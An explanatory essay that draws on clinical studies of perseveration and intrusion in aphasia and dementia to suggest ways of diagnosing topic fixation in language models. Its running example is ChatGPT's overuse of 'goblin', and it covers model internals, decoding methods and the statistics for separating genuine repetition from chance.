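# What clinical studies of perseveration suggest about diagnosing topic fixation in language models

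## Perseveration, intrusion and topic fixation: the background

Perseveration is the repetition or continuation of an earlier response when the situation calls for a different one. Clinicians often see it in people with strokes, head injuries, dementia or Parkinson's disease. The term dates from the mid-1890s, when the psychiatrist Clemens Neisser applied it to patients who answered different commands in the same way. Language models also return to content that nobody asked for, and some of the methods clinicians use to find the cause of a repeated error may help find the cause in a model.

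Corbett, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2007), in *The use of cueing to alleviate recurrent verbal perseverations*, tested LS, a 71-year-old retired mechanic who had had a stroke. When they showed him a drawing of a frog, he said "elephant", then changed it to "tangerine". He said "elephant" again for the next drawing, a tomato.

The second case comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. Barron Roth, a product manager at a technology company, said the chatbot called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin". He counted more than twenty unprompted mentions of goblins.

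In both cases a word appears where it doesn't belong. The two errors need different names because LS's second "elephant" can be traced to his own answer to the previous picture, while the first goblin in Roth's conversations can't be traced to anything Roth had typed.

### Perseveration, intrusion, fixation

To call a response a perseveration, an observer must be able to identify the earlier response it repeats. A few pictures after the tomato, LS called a pineapple a "kangaroo". The answer was as strange as "elephant", but Corbett and colleagues scored it as an unrelated error because he had not said the word before and no earlier picture had shown a kangaroo. They could not have distinguished the two errors without a complete record of the session. Clinicians divide perseveration into recurrent (an earlier response returns after a break), continuous (a current action continues when it should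 stop) and stuck-in-set (a rule or way of responding persists after it is no longer useful).

An intrusion is a response from outside the material that the task now covers, such as a word from an earlier list. *Shared processes resolve competition within and between episodic and semantic memory* reports tests of patients with damage to a region of the left frontal lobe, using lists of word pairs. One list paired "party" with "children", and the next paired "party" with "basket". If a patient answered "children" on the second list, the paper attributed the error to proactive interference, in which material learned earlier hinders similar new material. Only repeating an answer that was never correct, such as "balloon" on both lists, counted as perseveration. The distinction is not always clear, because the label depends on the scorer's judgement about where the word came from. *SNAFU*, a paper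 on scoring tests in which people list words from a category, gives the example of someone who is naming animals and says "human" and later "baby". A scorer who takes "baby" to mean a young human will mark a perseveration, while one who thinks it refers to no particular animal will mark an intrusion.

Topic fixation is a model's return to one subject, image or word more often than the request or a fair baseline warrants. The baseline matters because some repetition is normal. Healthy people give perseverative answers about 4% of the time in neuropsychological tests, according to earlier work cited by Corbett and colleagues. Likewise, in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI lists raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the creatures its models overused, but judges that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

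"Verbal tic" and "repetition loop" are narrower terms. A verbal tic is an expression that a model overuses with little regard to what the passage needs, such as Roth's goblins. A repetition loop is the output of the same sequence again and again. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop exactly. They treat the output as a series of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The output loops with cycle length n if, from some position T onward, every token w_t is the same as w_{t+n}. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) uses a more practical test, in which the same ten-token sequence must appear three times, at equal intervals, within 100 tokens, and the loop begins at the second appearance. Neither definition would cover a model that mentions goblins once in every third conversation.

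### One error, several causes

Two accounts could explain why LS said "elephant" when asked to name a tomato. Both involve residual activation, which is activity left over from an earlier response that can still compete with a new one. On the first account, "elephant" had too much residual activation. On the second, its residual activation was normal, but "tomato" was too weakly activated to overcome it. The error would sound the same either way, so a recording of the session can't show which account is right.

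The new word might have been weak because LS had lost his knowledge of tomatoes, or because he could no longer direct that knowledge to the task. The difference matters for treatment. When Corbett and colleagues gave him the first sound of the right word, he named 28% of the pictures correctly, up from 2%. They argue that such a cue works because the knowledge is still there, and that it might do little in semantic dementia, which destroys the knowledge itself. The cue can therefore help test whether the knowledge survives, as well as treat the patient. But it can't show whether the old word was too strong or the new one too weak, because a boost to "tomato" would help it overtake "elephant" in either case.

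Clinicians often mistake perseveration, tics, compulsions and other repetitive behaviours for one another, according to *We Move or Are We Moved?* (Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri, 2022). In *Perseveration and Other Repetitive Verbal Behaviors*, Christman, Boutsen and Buckingham (2004) distinguish perseveration from several other kinds of repetitive speech, including stuttering and echolalia (echoing another person's words). They advise considering the patient's fluency, the range of things the patient can say and the task that prompted the error, as well as the repeated words.

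Language models can also repeat themselves in the same way for different reasons. Mahaut and Franzon got small models to produce identical loops from two kinds of prompt and found that different internal components were involved in each. The remedy also depends on the cause. If a model keeps mentioning goblins because of a sentence in its instructions, deleting that sentence will stop it, but the deletion won't help if training was the cause.

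### Aphasia and the naming of a picture

Aphasia is an impairment of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In Wernicke's aphasia speech is fluent but comprehension is poor, in Broca's aphasia speech is halting, and in anomic aphasia the main difficulty is finding words. A 1984 study that Corbett and colleagues cite found that 83% of patients with Wernicke's aphasia, 50% with Broca's and 38% with anomic aphasia perseverated at least once over three verbal tasks. LS had a less common form, transcortical sensory aphasia. He spoke fluently and understood little, but could repeat words that he heard.

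Psychologists usually describe picture naming as a sequence of steps. The viewer recognises the object and recalls its meaning (a red fruit, soft, good in salads). The meaning activates the word "tomato" and, less strongly, the words for related things. The word then activates its speech sounds, or phonemes, which the speaker pronounces. "Activation" is a theoretical measure of how ready a word or sound is for use, and researchers don't observe it directly in the brain.

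A failure at the level of words should make a patient repeat a whole earlier word, as with LS's elephant, while a failure at the level of sounds should make them repeat fragments. Eaton, Marshall and Pring (2010), in *Like déjà vu all over again*, describe a man, TK, with jargon aphasia, a fluent form of aphasia in which much of the speech consists of wrong words and non-words. He named consecutive pictures as "foul", then a non-word that rhymes with it, then "goals" and "bowels", repeating a few sounds rather than a whole word. Eaton and colleagues warn, though, that the type of error only loosely matches the level of the failure. Some patients repeat entire non-words, which cannot have come from a store of known words, and one previously reported patient was impaired at the word level but produced mainly fragments.

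Comparing tasks gives firmer evidence than looking at errors alone. Corbett and colleagues used the same 64 object names in each of three tasks:

| Task | Correct | Perseverations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word at once | 96% | 0% |
| Reading a word aloud | 22% | 38% |
| Naming a picture | 8% | 39% |

LS could pronounce the words. He did worst at naming pictures, where a speaker can reach a word's sounds only through its meaning. A heard word supplies its own sounds, and a written word largely does. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared, a dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the system, though the inference is weaker if one task is simply harder than the other.

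### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such rounds. Because each added token becomes part of the model's input, a mention of a goblin in the second sentence can make another mention more likely in the tenth.

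The context is all the text the model is currently processing. It includes the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers and, usually before both, the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company or developer that runs the service. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns a context into probabilities. Training sets the weights, and in an ordinary chatbot they do not change during a conversation. An earlier answer can therefore affect a later one only through the context. A habit that appears in the first reply of a new conversation cannot be left over from a previous reply, unless the service has copied notes from old conversations into the new one, as some do.

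Most current models are a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this list. (The name has nothing to do with residual activation.) Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some of them help copy sequences that have already appeared. Other parts, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, process each token's list separately. Gemma-2B, one of the small models in *Repetition Neurons*, has 294,912 of these neurons in 18 layers.

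At the top of the stack the model computes a score z for each token i in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A decoding method then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Top-p sampling draws at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, the software draws from the first two and ignores the rest. The choice of method strongly affects looping. When Mahaut and Franzon had the model Pythia continue the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences with greedy decoding, it fell into repetition 82% of the time. Pythia is small and old by current standards, so this figure is weak evidence about today's chatbots.

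The weights come from several stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

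A reward can favour something its designers did not intend. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with creatures in them. In Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), the computer scientist Christoph Riedl says that a company may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, but the model may optimise for a very narrow version of it.

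### Features, ablation and steering

Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in a way that no clinician can inspect a patient's brain activity. A feature is a direction or unit in that internal activity that tracks an identifiable concept or pattern. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in the residual stream. If the activity moves along a direction whenever the text concerns mythical creatures, and seldom otherwise, researchers have a candidate for a creature feature. Finding that feature active during a sentence about goblins shows only a correlation.

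Ablation goes further by switching off a component, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero, and running the same text again. It is the counterpart of a lesion, except that the researcher can choose the site and undo the damage. If the model stops mentioning goblins, the component contributed to the habit. The habit need not be located there, since the ablation may have disrupted something more general that it also depended on. If the goblins persist, another component may be performing the same function.

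In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the model's internal activity, or removes it, while the model writes. If adding the creature direction brings goblins into a soup recipe, then activity along that direction is enough to produce them. This doesn't establish that it produced them in Roth's conversations, and removing the direction during conversations like his would be the better test of that.

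### Where the cause of a recurring topic could lie

There are five places to look.

1. **The prompt.** The system prompt or the user's request may ask for the topic, or merely invite it. The published part of OpenAI's "Nerdy" prompt calls for playful language and does not name a single creature.
2. **The conversation so far.** A pasted document or one of the model's own earlier answers may have introduced the topic. If it vanishes in a fresh conversation with the same prompt, the earlier text was probably carrying it. This is the nearest thing in a chatbot to LS's second elephant, and an investigator can measure the lag, the stretch of text between a response and its unwanted return.
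3. **The weights.** The topic then turns up in fresh conversations under many different prompts. An instruction can suppress it without removing it. OpenAI told its coding tool Codex to avoid goblins, and also published a command that strips the instruction out for users who want the goblins back.
4. **The training signal behind the weights.** Experiments on a finished model may find the components that produce a habit, but only a study of the training can explain how the habit got there. The explanation has practical value for the next model. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and it had the goblins too.
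5. **The method of choosing tokens.** The same weights and the same context may loop under greedy decoding and escape under sampling. Sampling has its own hazard, since one improbable draw can put a topic into the context, where it may then feed itself.

These causes can act together, as when the "Nerdy" prompt brought out a habit that a reward had trained into the weights. It is therefore useful to change one factor, hold the rest fixed and measure how much the rate of goblin mentions changes.

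Clinicians reason in much the same way when they present the same word to LS in speech, in print and as a picture. The comparison between patients and models concerns these methods of diagnosis and does not assume that a model has a brain or an illness. LS's stroke damaged an ability he once had, and his errors are judged against that ability. ChatGPT suffered no such injury. Its training made high-scoring answers more likely, as reinforcement learning is meant to do, and some of those answers mentioned goblins.

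## How clinicians classify perseverative and intrusive responses

According to Lamar and Libon's *Perseveration* (2018), Neisser supposed that perseveration came from a single deficit, which he couldn't identify but thought underlay disorders as different as psychosis and aphasia. The behaviour proved too varied for one deficit to explain, and within ten years clinicians were dividing it into types.

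Hugo Liepmann, a German neurologist, proposed three types of perseveration in 1905. In tonic perseveration, the patient freezes partway through an act, as when someone shakes a doctor's hand and can't let go. In clonic perseveration, the patient can't stop an activity, and may keep drawing circles. In intentional perseveration, the patient intends to do something new but repeats the previous action. Manoussaki (2002), in *Cognitive mechanisms underlying perseveration on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, gives the example of a patient who blows on a match and then blows on the next objects as well.

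The older names for types of perseveration don't correspond exactly to the modern ones. Manoussaki describes tonic perseveration as a failure to end an act once the task is complete, and equates it with stuck-in-set perseveration. She lists five names for this kind. But a locked handshake, the example in Lamar and Libon, looks more like continuous perseveration. Readers of older case reports therefore have to rely on what the patient did, because the label alone may be misleading.

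### Luria's two patients

In *Two Kinds of Motor Perseveration in Massive Injury of the Frontal Lobes* (1965), the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described two women with very large frontal lobe tumours. He argued that they perseverated for different reasons, and most of his evidence came from asking them to draw.

V. V. was a 42-year-old factory worker whose tumour extended to the motor structures beneath the cortex. When Luria asked her to draw one circle, she kept going round and couldn't stop. Yet she had no trouble changing tasks. When he asked for a cross and then a circle, she drew each one, though she covered both with repeated strokes. When he asked for a house, she drew its parts in order with hardly any repetition.

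V. Fed., aged 56, could stop a stroke when drawing but couldn't move on to the next figure. She drew a square correctly, then kept drawing squares when Luria asked for a circle or a cross. Later, after writing letters for her name, she wrote more letters when he asked her to copy a triangle. She said "Not that", tried again and wrote another row of letters. Luria guided her hand round the outline of a triangle, and she filled it with letters. She was still doing much the same after a thirty-minute break.

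Luria called patient V. V.'s problem "efferent" perseveration, meaning that the fault lay at the outgoing, motor end of the action. He thought that in another patient, V. Fed., the programme of action itself had become stuck. A clinician can tell the two apart by asking the patient to change tasks and seeing whether the patient does so.

However, when Luria asked V. V. to tap two beats without a model to copy, she tapped long, irregular runs. When he asked what rhythm she was tapping, she answered, "Two beats." She still remembered the instruction, but it no longer controlled her tapping.

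Luria's account of the behaviour is better supported than his account of the anatomy. He linked efferent perseveration to damage at the base of the frontal lobes and in the motor structures below, and getting stuck on one programme of action to damage on the outer surface of the frontal lobes. But he had only one patient of each kind. Both were disoriented and lacked initiative, and surgeons had already removed part of V. V.'s right frontal lobe.

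### Continuous, recurrent and stuck-in-set perseveration

In 1984, Sandson and Albert proposed the three-way classification of perseveration now in general use, and they developed it in a second paper in 1987. They gave each type its own clinical signs, faulty process and brain region. In *Perseverations in Alzheimer Disease* (2010), D'Antonio, Trojano and colleagues used simple tasks to bring out each type, and these tasks make the definitions more concrete.

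| | Continuous | Recurrent | Stuck-in-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | An action goes on without a break when it should stop | An earlier response returns in answer to a new item | A rule or way of responding persists after the task has changed |
| Eliciting task | Copy loops in groups of three | Name pictures, list animals, draw objects on request | Draw + under "plus" and ÷ under "divided", then swap them |
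| Example | The patient draws a long string of loops | LS says "elephant" for a tomato | The patient still puts + under "plus" after the swap |
| Proposed mechanism | Poor control of motor output | Traces of an earlier response remain too easy to reactivate | Impaired executive function, the control of plans and attention |
| Associated damage | Basal ganglia, deep structures that help control movement | Back of the left hemisphere | Frontal lobes |

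An earlier response can return without displacing the new one. D'Antonio and colleagues asked one woman to draw a daisy and then several other things, including a boat and a man. She drew the daisy correctly, then put a daisy inside both the boat and the man. Allison (1966), in *Perseveration as a Sign of Diffuse and Focal Brain Damage*, reports the same kind of blend in speech. After naming a fountain pen, a patient called a watch "your pen for telling the time", so he or she had evidently recognised the watch. A scorer who counted only complete substitutions would miss these errors. Roth's goblin is closer to them than to LS's elephant, because the chatbot was describing a flaw in his code when it mentioned the goblin.

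The type can also depend on what the examiner counts as the unit of repetition. If the unit is the figure, V. Fed.'s second square is a recurrent perseveration, because an earlier response has come back in answer to a new request. Her letters in the triangle fit the stuck-in-set type better, because the activity of writing can persist even if the letters change.

### One mechanism or several

In 1979 Goldberg and Tucker extended the second approach by sorting patients' drawings by how much of an earlier action the patient carried over: a single stroke, a whole element, a feature such as roundness, or an entire activity such as writing. Goldberg later argued that a single difficulty in ending or replacing an action already under way could produce all of these by acting at different levels of the action. V. Fed.'s drawings fit this idea. After she had been drawing circles, Luria gave her a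 cross to trace. She drew something like a flower and then a cross with bulging arms, carrying over only the roundness of the circles.

Sandson and Albert, by contrast, held that the three types come from three different processes. It is hard to decide between the two views by finding a patient with only one type, because either separate processes or a single kind of disturbance affecting only one level would produce that pattern.

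Drugs might provide a better test, because a drug that reduced only one type would suggest that the types have different mechanisms. Buckingham and Christman (2004), in *Perseveration in Neurogenic Communication Disorders*, summarise work by McNamara and Albert on drug effects. Drugs acting on dopamine can strengthen the ability to hold back unwanted responses, while drugs that raise acetylcholine can help block verbal intrusions. This difference is only weak evidence for separate mechanisms, since neither finding compares the three types directly.

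A third proposal is that perseveration comes from a deficit in voluntary attention. Ewing (1985), in *The Neurocognitive Mechanisms Underlying Perseveration*, tested eighteen patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, seven with frontal damage and eleven healthy people. She concluded that this deficit could account for 77.8% of the perseverative errors in the first group, and she saw similar errors in the frontal patients. All six patients with damage to both deep midline structures and the outer brain showed signs of the deficit, as did four of the six with only deep damage and one of the six with only shallow damage. These results suggest that much perseveration has a shared cause. But Ewing was testing her own model, and errors that an attention deficit could explain may have other causes.

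Attention seems a poor explanation for the perseveration of DW, a patient Buckingham (2007) describes in *Perseveration happens!*. After a stroke in the left temporal lobe, DW understood speech normally and could follow commands to close his eyes or blow out his cheeks, but when he tried to name things, he kept saying "paper" or "pepper". He called a toothbrush "pepper". When Buckingham offered him names for it, he rejected "paper", "pepper" and "TV" and accepted "toothbrush" at once. When Buckingham asked him again what it was, he said "Pepper", and then "No! I did it again."

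DW was following the task, but he realized his answer was wrong only after he had said it. His errors also clustered in the tasks that the stroke had impaired, such as naming pictures, repeating words and reading aloud. He made none when he only had to point to the picture of a word he heard, though he did say the perseverated word once during a test of simple commands, when he was getting tired. This selectivity is also a problem for Sandson and Albert's proposed mechanism, because if traces of old words were generally too strong, they should interfere more widely. Buckingham instead blames damage to the route by which the speaker reaches the new word.

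### Testing the scheme

If the three types have separate causes, a patient's score on one should be only weakly related to their scores on the others. Researchers tested this in 77 patients with disease of structures beneath the cortex. They took two measures each of recurrent perseveration, stuck-in-set perseveration and intrusions, then ran a principal components analysis, which finds scores that rise and fall together across people. The measures fell into two groups, one of recurrent perseverations and the other of stuck-in-set perseverations and intrusions. Patients who showed continuous perseveration in a drawing test tended to score high on the second group but not the first.

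Recurrent perseveration was distinct from the other two types, as Sandson and Albert would expect, but those two did not separate from each other. The choice of patients may partly explain this result. All of them had disease in deep brain structures closely connected to the frontal lobes, so one illness could easily disturb both movement and the control of plans.

A second group of researchers used brain scans to measure blood flow in 72 elderly people and patients with dementia. They compared it with errors in card sorting, where the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning. Stuck-in-set errors correlated with reduced flow in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Recurrent errors correlated with activity in the left parietal lobe, further back, but not with prefrontal flow. This agrees well with the anatomy that Sandson and Albert proposed. It also means a single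 total for "perseverative errors" on a card-sorting test may combine two different problems. However, the evidence is correlational, and dementia often reduces blood flow in several regions at once.

D'Antonio and colleagues had less success fitting their patients into the scheme. All 25 had mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease. All showed recurrent perseveration, and 76% showed the other two types as well. But 44% of the patients also produced perseverations that fit none of the three types. These were more common in patients with worse overall cognitive scores, which may mean that errors become harder to classify as the disease advances.

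The correlations still give the scheme some support. The numbers of continuous, recurrent and stuck-in-set errors were almost uncorrelated with one another (−0.08 to 0.04). Patients who did badly on the Stroop test, in which people must name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself, tended to make more stuck-in-set errors (correlation −0.59). With 25 patients, a moderate relation between the types could have gone undetected.

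These findings do not make perseveration in general a sign of frontal damage. Allison tested a man of 33 with a malignant tumour in the left frontal lobe repeatedly over some weeks and never saw him perseverate. In the same series, 16 of 24 patients with aphasia did perseverate, and their damage was often further back in the brain. None of the 16 perseverated on every test, and 11 did so only in activities that depended on speech and language. Allison found that perseveration occurred in tasks that relied on the particular ability the damage had impaired. The distribution of errors across tasks may therefore be more useful for diagnosis than their total number.

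### Repetition that clinicians exclude

Christman and colleagues contrast perseveration with the first five behaviours below, and Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri discuss tics, which can take the form of words. The behaviours usually differ in where the repeated material comes from or how it relates to what the person is trying to say.

| Behaviour | What the person does | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
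| Echolalia | Repeats someone else's words | The material comes from the other speaker |
| Palilalia | Says their own word or phrase several times over | The words were appropriate the first time, and no new response has yet come due |
| Speech automatism | Produces the same word or syllables whatever the task | The form needs no earlier answer to copy and may be nearly all the person can say |
| Repeated attempts at a word | Makes several tries, each a little different | The tries are aimed at the present word |
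| Neurogenic stuttering | Repeats a sound, syllable, word or phrase | The repeated piece belongs to the present message |
| Vocal tic | Makes a sudden sound or says a word out of context | An urge usually comes first, and the person can often hold the tic back for a time |

Palilalia is the hardest of these to exclude because it prolongs an utterance that should have ended, which is nearly the definition of continuous perseveration. Clinicians often rely on the patient's wider diagnosis to tell the two apart. Christman and colleagues associate palilalia with movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease.

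Repeated attempts pose a different difficulty, because two processes can operate in one answer. Buckingham asked DW to repeat "keep" and then "big". DW responded to "big" with "keep", followed by two variations on it that sound like attempts at the previous word. Clinicians call a run of attempts that gets closer to its target *conduite d'approche* and one that moves further away *conduite d'écart*. Sounds left over from an earlier word could be one cause of *conduite d'écart*.

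DW's "paper" was probably not a speech automatism, although it kept returning over about half a year. He spoke fluently, could talk about the news, and produced the word mostly when someone tested him. Buckingham suspects that the repetition began in the first session, when DW struggled for several minutes to find "newspaper" and ended in tears, but he has no other explanation for why this word persisted.

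An investigator can easily check a chatbot for echolalia by searching the context for "goblin" to see whether the user wrote it first. Most of the remaining distinctions depend on knowing what the speaker was trying to say, which is harder to establish for a model. Investigators also shouldn't expect a model to report the urge that precedes a tic.

### Where intrusions begin

The word-list studies define an intrusion by the source of the response, whereas Shindler and colleagues (1984), in *Intrusions and Perseverations*, define it by timing. They call a repeated response a perseveration if it comes immediately after the earlier one and an intrusion if other items come between. By that rule, LS's "elephant" for the tomato is a perseveration, because he had just said the word. If he had said it again five pictures later, it would have been an intrusion. Sandson and Albert would call both errors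 recurrent perseveration.

Shindler and colleagues examined 22 people with presumed Alzheimer's disease, 22 with other dementias, 20 with aphasia and 17 healthy controls. They separated intrusions from immediate perseverations because they found only low correlations between the two errors. Intrusions were most common in Alzheimer's disease and Wernicke's aphasia. Immediate perseverations were most common in Wernicke's aphasia and in dementia caused by hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. They suggest that an intrusion occurs when a person can't retrieve the right answer from long-term memory and takes a recent one from short-term memory. They think immediate perseverations result more from poor monitoring of one's own speech and difficulty in changing mental set.

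This is hard to reconcile with the study of 77 patients, in which intrusions were associated with stuck-in-set errors. The two studies may have counted different things under the same name. A scorer can avoid much of this confusion by recording the source and lag of the repeated response, as the best single-patient studies do, before classifying it.

### Returning to a subject in conversation

In all the tests so far, the examiner knows the right answer. Conversation has no such standard, and there is much less evidence on people who keep returning to a subject.

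Allison gives a good example of a theme continuing after the question had changed. He asked a veteran of the First World War how many halfpennies there were in a penny, and the man correctly said "two". When Allison then asked for the names of some vegetables, the man began "half . . . half . . . a quarter . . . an eighth" before listing carrots, celery and turnips. He was producing new words on the old subject, not just repeating his earlier answer. Most of Allison's patients who perseverated did so markedly in casual talk, though in this case it lasted for only one question.

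Allison quotes notes from the Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander on a longer-lasting case. A schoolboy who had lost part of his right temporal lobe in an operation sometimes repeated a sentence, or "returned to the same train of thought". He was having epileptic fits at the time. The passage doesn't include the topic or how often he raised it, so he can't be compared with other boys who had a favourite topic.

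Clinicians also use "topic perseveration" for some people with brain injuries, dementia, autism or fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. The same behaviour could have different causes in these groups. Someone with dementia may repeat a story because they have forgotten telling it. An autistic person may raise a subject because it interests them, and calling this "perseveration" assumes a failure that nobody has demonstrated. Neither case need involve an earlier response that has stayed too active.

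A recurring subject is the closest clinical match to topic fixation in language models, but it is also the part of the clinical literature with the weakest controls. A convincing study would need to record what the other speaker said, count how often the person raised the subject without a prompt, and compare that rate with the rate in comparable people having similar conversations. It would also need to test whether the subject comes back with a different listener or on a different day.

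### Counting repetition automatically

Software can count some of these responses. In *Correlating natural language processing and automated speech analysis with clinician assessment*, Yeung, Iaboni and colleagues (2021) asked five clinicians to rate 30 short recordings of people describing a picture. Ten recordings came from people with Alzheimer's disease, ten from people with mild cognitive impairment and ten from healthy controls. The clinicians, who did not know the diagnoses, agreed well in their ratings of perseveration, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

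The researchers then calculated 540 measures from each recording and its transcript, and 93 of them correlated with the perseveration ratings. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 27, so the excess is encouraging. But many of the measures overlap, so the 93 correlations aren't all independent evidence.

Among the most closely related was a measure of how much one utterance shares its words with another. The program turns each utterance into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its words, and calculates the cosine distance between each pair of vectors a and b:

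d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In the simplest version, each number counts how often a word occurs. "The boy falls" and "the boy laughs" share two of their three words, so their distance is one third. "The boy falls" and "a child slips" share none, so their distance is 1, although they could describe the same event. People the clinicians rated as more perseverative had smaller distances between their utterances. They also used a narrower vocabulary and strayed further from the picture.

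Yeung and colleagues advise caution about these results because most of the ratings were "not present" or "mild" and the recordings lasted only about a minute. Their rating guide also grouped immediate repetition, persistence after failure and delayed intrusions under one heading, so the software tracked a mixture of the errors that Shindler and colleagues had tried to separate.

The distance measure has another weakness as a test for topic fixation, which is that it is sensitive to repeated wording, and a person can stay on one subject for an hour while changing the words. It would also barely change if a chatbot mentioned a goblin once in each of twenty long answers, because the rest of the vocabulary would keep the answers far apart. Comparing speech with the picture is more promising because it measures how far the speech departs from what the task called for.

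## Single-patient studies: why an old word replaces a new one

Psychologists detect residual activation in healthy people through priming. A person who has just said or read a word recognises it faster the next time. The residue rarely causes errors, because the next word normally has much more activation. In patients who perseverate, as with LS's "elephant", either the old word is activated too strongly or the new one too weakly.

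### Too much of the old word, or too little of the new

The first explanation is that the old word is too strong. Buckingham's *Perseveration happens!* mentions two versions of this. The brain may fail to suppress a word after using it, or the word's activation may fade too slowly. *Jargon Busting*, Pilkington's 2019 thesis on jargon aphasia, calls this explanation "failure to inhibit" and the second, weak input from the new word, "failure to activate". According to Eaton and colleagues, most modern theories favour the second.

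A single error can't show which explanation is right, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a new word normally reaches 10 units of activation, while the previous word still has 6 units when the next picture appears and 3 units one picture later. The new word then wins both times. If damage cuts the new word to 4 units, it loses to the previous word, at 6, but still beats the word before that, at 3. If the new word keeps its 10 units but the residue doubles, the new word loses to the previous word, at 12, but still beats the one before that, at 6. A patient with either problem would make the same mistake on the same trial.

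In symbols, let N be the activation of the new word and L the lag, with L = 1 for the trial immediately before. The residue of a word from L trials ago is

R(L) = R₀ e^(−L/τ)

where R₀ sets its initial strength and τ how slowly it fades. The old word wins when R(L) is greater than N. On the first explanation R₀ or τ is too large, and on the second N is too small.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens in other tasks and over time:

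| | Old word too active | New word too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | Any task that uses the same words, including those the patient does well | Mainly the tasks that the damage has impaired |
| Next word easy to find | The old word may still win | The new word usually wins |
| Fall with lag | Slower than normal, if the residue fades slowly | At the normal rate for a residue |
| Naming recovers | Perseveration may continue | Perseveration declines without separate treatment |

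These are differences of degree. An overactive residue would also do most harm when the next word is hard to find, so finding more perseveration on hard words would do little to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing tasks is more informative, but the tasks have to be well matched. DW did not perseverate when he only had to point to pictures, which fits the weak-input explanation. But pointing doesn't require a spoken word, so even if "paper" was overactive, he may have had no occasion to say it.

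### Three patients and a test for chance

A repeated word can also be a coincidence. A patient who says "cup" to a fifth of all pictures will often say it twice in a row, even if one trial has no effect on the next. Cohen and Dehaene (1998) developed statistical tools in *Competition between past and present* to separate these coincidences from a real effect of earlier trials.

The study analysed the naming errors of three patients, each with damage at a different stage between seeing a picture and saying its name. R.A.V. repeated whole words from earlier trials, D.U.M. repeated single phonemes, and Y.M. carried over visual features. In an invented example of the last kind, the long, thin shape of a pencil might carry over and lead a patient to see the next object as a knife.

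In all three patients, the probability that an error came from an earlier trial fell exponentially as the lag increased. Cohen and Dehaene took this as a sign that something inside the system was decaying, such as the activation of earlier responses. They proposed that when a stage of processing loses its normal input, activity left over from earlier trials is no longer overcome and causes perseveration. Depending on the stage, the material that returns may be words, sounds or shapes.

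This proposal is appealing because it explains all three patients with one mechanism. It is also possible that damage made activity persist abnormally in three different parts of the system, but that explanation is more complicated.

To test whether repeats are due to chance, the investigator shuffles the order of the trials, keeping each picture with the patient's response to it. A favourite word remains as common as before, but any effect of the preceding trial disappears. The average over many shuffles is the number of repeats expected by chance at each lag.

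In an invented example, a patient makes 200 naming errors. For each error, the investigator checks whether the patient gave the same response one trial earlier, two trials earlier, and so on up to five.

| Lag | Observed repeats | Expected after shuffling | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 6 | 32 |
| 2 | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The excess halves with each step. As a share of the 200 errors it is 16%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, which follows the formula

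excess(L) = 0.32 e^(−0.69L)

A hypothetical second patient might also produce 92 repeats, but about 18 at every lag, because he has a favourite word. Shuffling his trials would still give about 18 at every lag, so there would be no excess. The two patients have the same total, but only the first patient's errors depend on what came just before.

Berthier, Santana-Moreno and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the past, owning the present, and future*, used a version of this test on IMC, a 34-year-old woman with aphasia after a stroke. They looked back up to fifteen trials from each error and stopped at the first match. This way of counting has a trap, because chance matches now decline with lag too. If P is the probability of a match on any one trial, the probability that the first match comes at lag L is

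(1 − P)^(L−1) P

If P is 0.2, for example, that is 20% at lag 1, 16% at lag 2 and about 13% at lag 3. The investigator therefore can't conclude anything from a falling curve without comparing it with the shuffled one.

The shuffled counts also need a correction, because an error matched at lag 1 can't be counted again at lag 2. In IMC's shuffled lists, an average of 26.65 errors remained unmatched after lag 1, and an average of 0.20 matched at lag 2. Only 22 errors remained unmatched after lag 1 in her real list, so the corrected expectation at lag 2 is 0.20 ÷ 26.65 × 22, or about 0.17.

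IMC misnamed 27 of 60 pictures, and 11 of these errors matched an earlier trial, compared with about two expected by chance. Five of the matches were at lag 1, where the expected number was 0.35. If matches are independent, five or more would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. The evidence for longer lags is much weaker. Berthier and colleagues also report significant excesses at lags 11 and 13, but each rests on one match. The expected number at lag 11 was 0.11, so at least one match would occur there by chance about one time in ten, and they examined fifteen lags. The chi-squared test they used is unreliable when expected numbers are this small.

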